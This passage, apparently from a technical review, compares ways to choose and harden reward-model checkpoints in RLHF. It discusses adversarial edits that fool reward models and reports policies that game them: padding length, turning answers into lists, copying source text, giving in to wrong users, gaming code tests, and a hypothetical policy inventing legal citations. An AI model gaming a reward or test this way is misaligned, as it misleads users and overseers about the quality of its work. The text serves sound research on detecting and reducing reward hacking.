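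To choose a checkpoint with either search, the developer should attack each checkpoint separately with the same budget. Responses found by attacking one checkpoint are failures of that checkpoint by construction, so scoring the others on them would bias the comparison against it. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on one published reward model transferred weakly or not at all to others. Checkpoints of one run probably share more weaknesses than those models do, and the search misses any error that both reward models make, so the second reward model should not be a neighbouring checkpoint.

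The size of the search budget can also change the result. Tamber and colleagues attacked an ordinary and a hardened version of a retriever, a model that scores documents for a search query, with random edits such as swapped letters and repeated words. A modest search succeeded on 72% of texts with the ordinary version and 9% with the hardened one. A larger search raised those rates to 99.7% and 78%. If an attack succeeds against nearly every checkpoint, the number of edits it needs is more informative than its success rate.

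### What adversarial training shows about the validation loss

Developers can also add the responses found by a search to the training data. Studies of this adversarial training compare reward models trained in different ways, rather than checkpoints from one run. But some report validation loss or benchmark scores alongside robustness, which shows whether choosing by the loss or score would have picked the more robust model.

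Tamber and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models with a penalty for scoring an edited response above the original. They then edited rejected responses to 100 prompts until they outscored the preferred response or the search ran out:

| Strength of the penalty | Validation loss | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 93.3% |
| Weak | 0.176 | 87.3% |
| Medium | 0.174 | 67.0% |
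| Strong | 0.182 | 29.7% |

Choosing by lowest loss selects the medium penalty, although the strong one allows less than half as many successful attacks. Tamber and colleagues chose the three strengths so that the medium one would have the lowest loss, so the dip in the second column is partly by design, but the steady fall in the third column is not. The attack uses the same kind of edits as the training, which favours the strong penalty, but attacks using two other kinds of word swap also succeeded less often as the penalty grew.

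They also trained 8-billion-parameter policies against reward models that combined four kinds of adversarial training. The validation losses were 0.157 for the ordinary reward model, 0.154 for the one with medium-strength adversarial training and 0.158 for the one with high-strength training. With the larger of two KL penalties, an AI judge preferred the high-strength model's policy in 46% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 39%. With the smaller penalty, the split was 46.5% to 42.5%. Choosing between these two reward models by loss would have kept the ordinary one, which produced the worse policies, although a difference of 0.001 is close to a tie. Choosing among all three by loss would have kept the medium-strength model, whose policies were not significantly different from the high-strength model's.

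Benchmark scores were no more informative in Bukharin and colleagues' study. They added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the training data in each of two rounds, after which their attack no longer worked. The reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, but the policy could train two to three times as long before it stopped improving. Searching for the pairs and retraining raised total compute from 224 to 672 A100 hours.

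Retraining does not remove the need for a new test. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, researchers retrained reward models in two ways and then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against them:

| Reward model used in training | Gives in to a user who is wrong | Length of summaries (tokens) | Games code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
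| Original | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Retrained with Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on attacks by the study's own adversary | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |

Both methods helped, but more than half of the increase in code gaming remained. The researchers attribute the weaker results of Bukharin and colleagues' method to biases that both of its reward models learned from the same training data.

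### Comparing the high-scoring tails

An average gold reward can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, therefore compare whole distributions. They rescale the reward model's scores and the gold rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b).

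Here a and a′ are the scores of two different responses, b and b′ are the gold rewards of two different responses, and k is a similarity function that equals 1 when two numbers are identical and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. The MMD is zero when the two distributions are the same.

They applied it to four rounds of RLHF. In each round they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model, and trained a policy for 6,000 steps, measuring the MMD every 300 steps on 2,000 held-out instructions. When they trained each reward model on the data from all rounds so far, the gap between average score and average gold reward narrowed from round to round. Within each round, the MMD fell at first and then rose again at high KL, and it rose fastest in the first round. In that round, the policies' average gold reward also fell beyond a KL of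 about 200 and became negative.

The MMD has two weaknesses as a way to choose a checkpoint. First, it ignores which response received which score, so a checkpoint that gave every response the gold reward of some other response would have an MMD near zero, however badly it ranked them. Second, it changes little when only a small tail of the scores differs. If 1% of the scores come from a different distribution and the rest match, MMD² is at most about 0.0002, which is probably within chance variation for 2,000 responses. The MMD becomes more useful once training has moved most responses into the high-scoring range.

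The developer can make a more direct check using data already collected in the best-of-n test. For each checkpoint, they can take the three highest-scoring responses to each of the 500 prompts and plot the gold rewards of those 1,500 responses. A cluster of very low gold rewards points to rare, severe errors that a good average would hide, and reading those responses may show what they have in common.

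## Avoiding the choice: fixed stopping, averaging, ensembles and regularisation

Testing every checkpoint for robustness requires hacked pairs, a gold reward or a lot of computing time. A developer can also make the result depend less on which checkpoint they keep by fixing the stopping point in advance, combining several reward models or changing the training itself. These methods work best against errors that differ from run to run, and do much less about errors that every run learns from the same preference data.

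### One epoch

The practice of training reward models for a single epoch goes back at least to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following system. Zhu and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper as having observed that the test loss can get worse after the first epoch. During that epoch, the model scores each pair before training on it, so the loss on each batch estimates the loss on unseen pairs. From the second epoch on, the model can also lower its training loss by memorising individual pairs.

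The protection is weaker when pairs overlap. Four ranked responses to one prompt make six pairs, with each response in three of them, so one epoch over all six pairs shows the model every response three times.

Tamber and colleagues found that one epoch worked best for their reward models. They trained their document retrievers for up to two epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lower validation loss. But they also used validation loss to choose the reward models' learning rate from five values between 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the learning rate can move the weights about as far as doubling the number of steps, so choosing the rate was partly choosing how long to train.

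The amount of training in one epoch also varies widely between projects. It is about 39 steps on the smaller of Liu and colleagues' two mixes and 359 in the runs of Coste and colleagues. In 39 steps a model has little opportunity to memorise pairs, but training may also end before it has learned much about hacked responses. In the *WorldPM* runs described earlier, the early checkpoints relied heavily on length, and a short single epoch could stop at that stage. The convention is a reasonable default for a developer with plenty of data and no reliable validation set, but it doesn't show that the last checkpoint resists hacking.

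### Averaging the weights of several runs

A developer who has trained several reward models can merge them instead of picking one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, do this in three steps:

1. Start every reward model from the same pretrained language model.
2. Fine-tune each one on the same preference data, but vary the order of the pairs, the learning rate and the dropout rate (how often training switches off parts of the network at random). Some of the models also start from different checkpoints of the language model's earlier fine-tuning.
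3. Average each weight over all the models, and use the result as a single reward model.

Training costs as much as all the runs together, but scoring a response costs no more than with one model.

It is surprising that averaging weights works, because two networks can compute the same function with different weights. Suppose networks A and B each have two internal units. In A, the first unit measures correctness and adds it to the score, while the second measures length and subtracts it. B has the same units in the opposite order, so both networks score a response as correctness minus length. If we average their weights, each unit measures the average of correctness and length, and both output weights become (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged network gives every response a score of zero.

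A shared pretrained model largely prevents this, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and the units keep their roles. Ramé and colleagues confirmed that merged reward models were at least as accurate as an interpolation between the original models' accuracies. They note that this result does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights.

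They also explain why merging might remove errors, using a simplified model in which each run learns some of a set of independent features. If a share p of the runs has learned a feature, averaging the runs' scores multiplies the feature's effect by p. Averaging their parameters multiplies it by p², because the feature shrinks by a factor of p in both the internal representation and the last layer. With six runs, a quirk that only one learned keeps 17% of its effect when scores are averaged and 3% when parameters are averaged. A feature that all six learned keeps its full effect under both methods.

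Their experiments support this. When they flipped 25% of the training labels, the merged model reproduced fewer of those labels than an average of the models' scores did, and it was more accurate on summaries from new policies.

They then trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. The policy trained with a merger of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against the policy trained with the best single one. The language model that had labelled the training pairs also judged these comparisons, so human readers might have preferred the first policy by a different margin. Quality, as scored by a separate, larger reward model, rose and then collapsed during training, and the collapse came later when more models were merged.

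The method still involved some selection. Ramé and colleagues ranked their reward models by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries generated by other policies, some of which had already been trained with RLHF, and merged the models in order, starting with the most accurate. Merging ten models delayed hacking longer than merging six, but the policy's peak performance was no higher, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate. A developer without a test set so close to actual use would have to merge every run or rank the runs by validation loss.

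### Averaging checkpoints of one run

*WARM* also includes a small test of averaging within a run, which interpolates between the weights of one reward model's checkpoints at 8,000 and 10,000 steps. The mixtures did not lose accuracy on the 92,000 pairs, but the gain was larger, though still modest, when the two models came from runs that differed more. The plotted accuracies, including those of merged models with different learning rates or starting points, all lie between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Averaging the two checkpoints' scores gave nearly the same accuracy as averaging their weights.

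The p² argument may explain why checkpoints of one run gain less from averaging. Whatever the model learned in its first 8,000 steps is probably still present in both checkpoints, so it keeps its full weight. A feature that appeared only in the last 2,000 steps drops to a quarter of its weight. Averaging checkpoints should therefore help if the model mostly memorises individual pairs late in training, but it would do some harm if that is when the model learns to rely less on length.

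This test measured accuracy, and reward models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well they resist hacking. But averaging two saved checkpoints takes almost no compute, so a developer can add the average to the candidates and test it in the same way as the others.

### Ensembles

An ensemble keeps its reward models separate and combines their scores. Coste and colleagues compared the mean of the scores, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ here sets how heavily disagreement counts. The invented scores below show how the three differ, with λ = 0.5:

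| Response | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Overrated by one model | 3.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| Overrated by all | 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9, 3.2 | 3.00 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

The mean ranks the second response above the ordinary one because a single model scores it too high. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank it below the ordinary one. All three methods give the third response the highest score.

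The scale of the scores matters here, although it does not for a single model in best-of-n. Doubling all the scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be chosen to match their scale. The arbitrary constant in each model's scores also causes a problem. If one model scores everything 5 points lower than the rest, the minimum is always that model's score and the ensemble has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues added their penalty on the sum of each pair's scores to prevent this.

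In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, ensembles of five small reward models raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. With flipped labels, averaging the five models' rewards still led to overoptimisation, while worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimisation did not. These gains are relative to the average single model, so a developer who could identify the best of the five would gain less from the ensemble.

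In reinforcement learning, taking the ensemble's minimum reward and penalising its variance both reduced overoptimisation, but each eliminated it only with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to eliminate it, and the resulting policy had a clearly lower gold reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members also came from separately pretrained models. For best-of-64 summaries with their largest reward models, these were the win rates over the initial policy:

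| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean score | 90.0% |

Unlike in the experiments with flipped labels, the mean usually did about as well as the more cautious combinations, and the minimum did worse overall. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward fell most often with single models. It fell least often with ensembles of separately pretrained models, and then only at the smallest model size.

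The advantage of separate pretraining follows from how averaging works. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average of k models has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ) / k.

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5. The figures given earlier for the largest summarisation models suggest that models differing only in their fine-tuning seed still have a lot in common. Checking one model's scores against another's revealed only about half as much inflation when the two shared a pretraining seed as when they didn't. Checkpoints from one run also share a fine-tuning seed, so comparing their scores would probably reveal even less.

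Merging weights requires models that share a pretrained model, whereas ensembles benefit from members that were pretrained separately. An ensemble can also mix different architectures, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge, but it has to run every member on every response.

Some reward hacks persist even when the ensemble's members are pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue policy against such an ensemble, about half of its answers became lists, as happened with single reward models. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. A policy trained for factual accuracy in news summaries learned to write short ones with few numbers, which reduces the chances for error. The ensemble could not flag any of this as uncertain because its members agreed. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline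 cases but poorly for text far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

*WARM* has the same weakness, and Ramé and colleagues give the example of reward models that all rely on the length of a summary. A developer would most like a checkpoint test to catch errors such as reliance on lists, length or copying, because combining reward models does not remove them.

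### Softening the labels

Iterative Data Smoothing, the method of Zhu and colleagues, lets the model revise the labels it trains on. Each label starts at 1 for the judge's choice. After every epoch, the software replaces it with

new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · (model's probability for that choice).

In their experiments with language models, β was 0.7. The table shows what happens to a label if the model keeps giving the same probability:

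| Model's probability for the judge's choice | Label after 1 epoch | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The second row is typical of a rare comparison about which the model has learned little. Its label moves towards one half, which stops further training from pushing the two scores apart without limit, the problem in the three-armed bandit. In the third row, the model gives the higher score to the response the judge rejected. The label stays above the model's probability, so training still moves the model towards the judge's choice, but this effect weakens with each epoch and has almost gone after three. That helps if the judge made a mistake. But if this judge was the only one who checked a citation, the method removes almost all the influence of the most useful label in the data.

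Zhu and colleagues tested the method on dialogue data relabelled by a 6-billion-parameter reward model. With softened labels, the validation loss fell and then levelled off, while ordinary training overfitted. Policies trained against the ordinary reward model overoptimised within a few thousand steps, but the gold reward kept growing for policies trained against the soft-label model.

This procedure still uses the lowest-loss rule. For both methods, the researchers chose the reward model with the lowest validation loss. They also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, since a poor model would produce poor labels for the next epoch. The experiment can count as mild support for the rule, because the method with the lower loss also produced the better policies.

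Stopping also matters in theory, because Zhu and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method has only one resting point, where every label is one half and the model has no preferences. Their guarantee for common comparisons applies only while β times the training time is much less than 1, and with a β of 0.7 the product exceeds 1 within two epochs. The evidence that the method works with language models therefore comes from the experiments, not from the theorem. Zhu and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to random variation in the labels but accept that bias may contribute. If most judges prefer answers with invented citations, the model's predictions will match that preference, and the softened labels will keep the bias.

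### Keeping the scores of a batch near zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the problem to the model's internal representations. The score is the product of the length of the last layer's weight vector, the length of the representation, and the cosine of the angle between them. They found that the weight vector's length stays within about 2% of 1 during training, so the growing gaps between scores must come from the representations, whose lengths become more spread out as training goes on. Stretching some representations more than others can change rankings, which makes this growth more harmful than a uniform change of scale.

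Their remedy adds a term to the loss:

λ · (average of all scores in the batch)².

The derivative of this term is the same for every response in the batch and depends only on the batch average, so a batch with scores of 10 and −10 incurs no penalty. The formula therefore doesn't support their argument that the term restrains extreme scores by pushing on each response in proportion to its own score. Over many random batches, the term discourages the model from scoring all responses to some prompts much higher than all responses to others. The penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues does the same more directly, one pair at a time. Neither penalty directly narrows the gap between the two scores in a pair.

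The measured results are still good. Hong and colleagues trained reward models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on responses from 17 language models, with a published reward model as the gold standard. Ordinary training produced a rank correlation of 0.705 with the gold reward on new prompts, but only 0.587 when the responses also came from language models absent from the training data. An ordinary validation set would miss this drop because it has no such responses. The penalised models agreed best with the gold reward in every condition Hong and colleagues tested. During policy training, the gold reward stagnated in the second half of the run with the ordinary reward model but kept improving with the penalised one.

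With 8-billion-parameter models, the strength of the penalty changed what the reward model was good at. RM-Bench, the benchmark with several response styles, separates easy pairs, where the better response also has the richer style, from hard ones, where the worse response does:

| Penalty λ | Hard pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
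| 0.001 | 52.1% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The first row is Skywork's own published model, so other details of its training may differ. Across the other three rows, accuracy on hard pairs rises by nearly 8 points while overall accuracy barely changes, so choosing λ by overall accuracy would be almost random.

Hong and colleagues picked 0.001 as a compromise and trained a small policy with it. Its responses averaged 1,337 in length, compared with 2,180 for the policy trained with Skywork's model. That difference is too large to be chance, and it suggests that their policy had less to gain from padding. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 9.0%, against 8.4% for the Skywork policy, a difference small enough to be chance.

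### When regularisation lowers the loss but not the risk

Adversarial training can also act as regularisation. Tamber and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models with several additions to the loss and computed the ordinary validation loss of each. They then ran the same kind of attack as before, trying up to about 131,000 edited versions of each rejected response:

| Addition to the training | Validation loss | Success of random edits | Success of gradient-guided word swaps |
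|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scores for paraphrases | 0.171 | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 0.173 | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| Random edits | 0.174 | 67.0% | 88.0% |
| Small changes to the model's input vectors | 0.174 | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | 0.176 | 73.7% | 68.3% |
| All of these except paraphrases | 0.177 | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| None | 0.184 | 93.3% | 95.3% |

The model from ordinary training has the highest loss of the seven and is also the easiest to attack. Among the other six, however, the model with the lowest loss is almost as easy to attack as the ordinary one, and the most robust model has the highest loss. These six losses differ by at most 0.006, so their order may be partly luck, but a developer using the lowest-loss rule would still have relied on it to choose a model.

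Paraphrase training looked better in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but they didn't search for text changes that score highly. Reinforcement learning does push a policy towards high-scoring text, so the attack results are probably a closer guide to it, although a policy rarely writes the garbled text that these attacks produce.

### Stopping or choosing the policy

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and limit what the policy does with it. Stopping policy training early keeps the policy from reaching the responses that the reward model overrates most. The reward model's score can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising during overoptimisation. The best number of steps also varies between experiments, so the developer needs some measure of gold reward. All the errors remain in the reward model, and they will matter again if somebody later trains a policy for longer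 or with a weaker KL penalty.

Policy training produces checkpoints too, and these raise their own problem of selection. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, propose a way to choose among them from the training log alone:

1. Take the prompts from the last stretch of training before the checkpoint, for example 100 steps.
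2. Measure how uncertain the policy was about each prompt, as the average negative log-probability of the tokens in its answers.
3. Keep the most uncertain few per cent of the prompts.
4. Average the reward on those prompts, and choose the checkpoint with the highest average.

With 8 prompts per step, 100 steps contain 800 prompts, and the top 3% is 24 prompts. The idea is that nearly all checkpoints do well on easy prompts, so hard prompts separate the checkpoints better.

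Nguyen and colleagues tested this on mathematics with three policies of up to about 1 billion parameters. They trained the policies on one set of school problems and compared the methods on four benchmarks, giving 12 comparisons. Their method did better than choosing by reward on a validation set in eight, worse in three and equally well in one. It did better than keeping the last checkpoint in eight and worse in four. Each figure is an average of three runs, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the main advantage may be that the method needs no validation set.

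Their reward came from checking whether the answers were right. With a learned reward model, the same procedure could select the wrong checkpoint. Suppose the reward model gives high scores to invented citations, and the policy has learned to use them on legal questions it can't answer. Its reward on its most uncertain prompts then goes up, and the procedure selects the checkpoint that invents citations.
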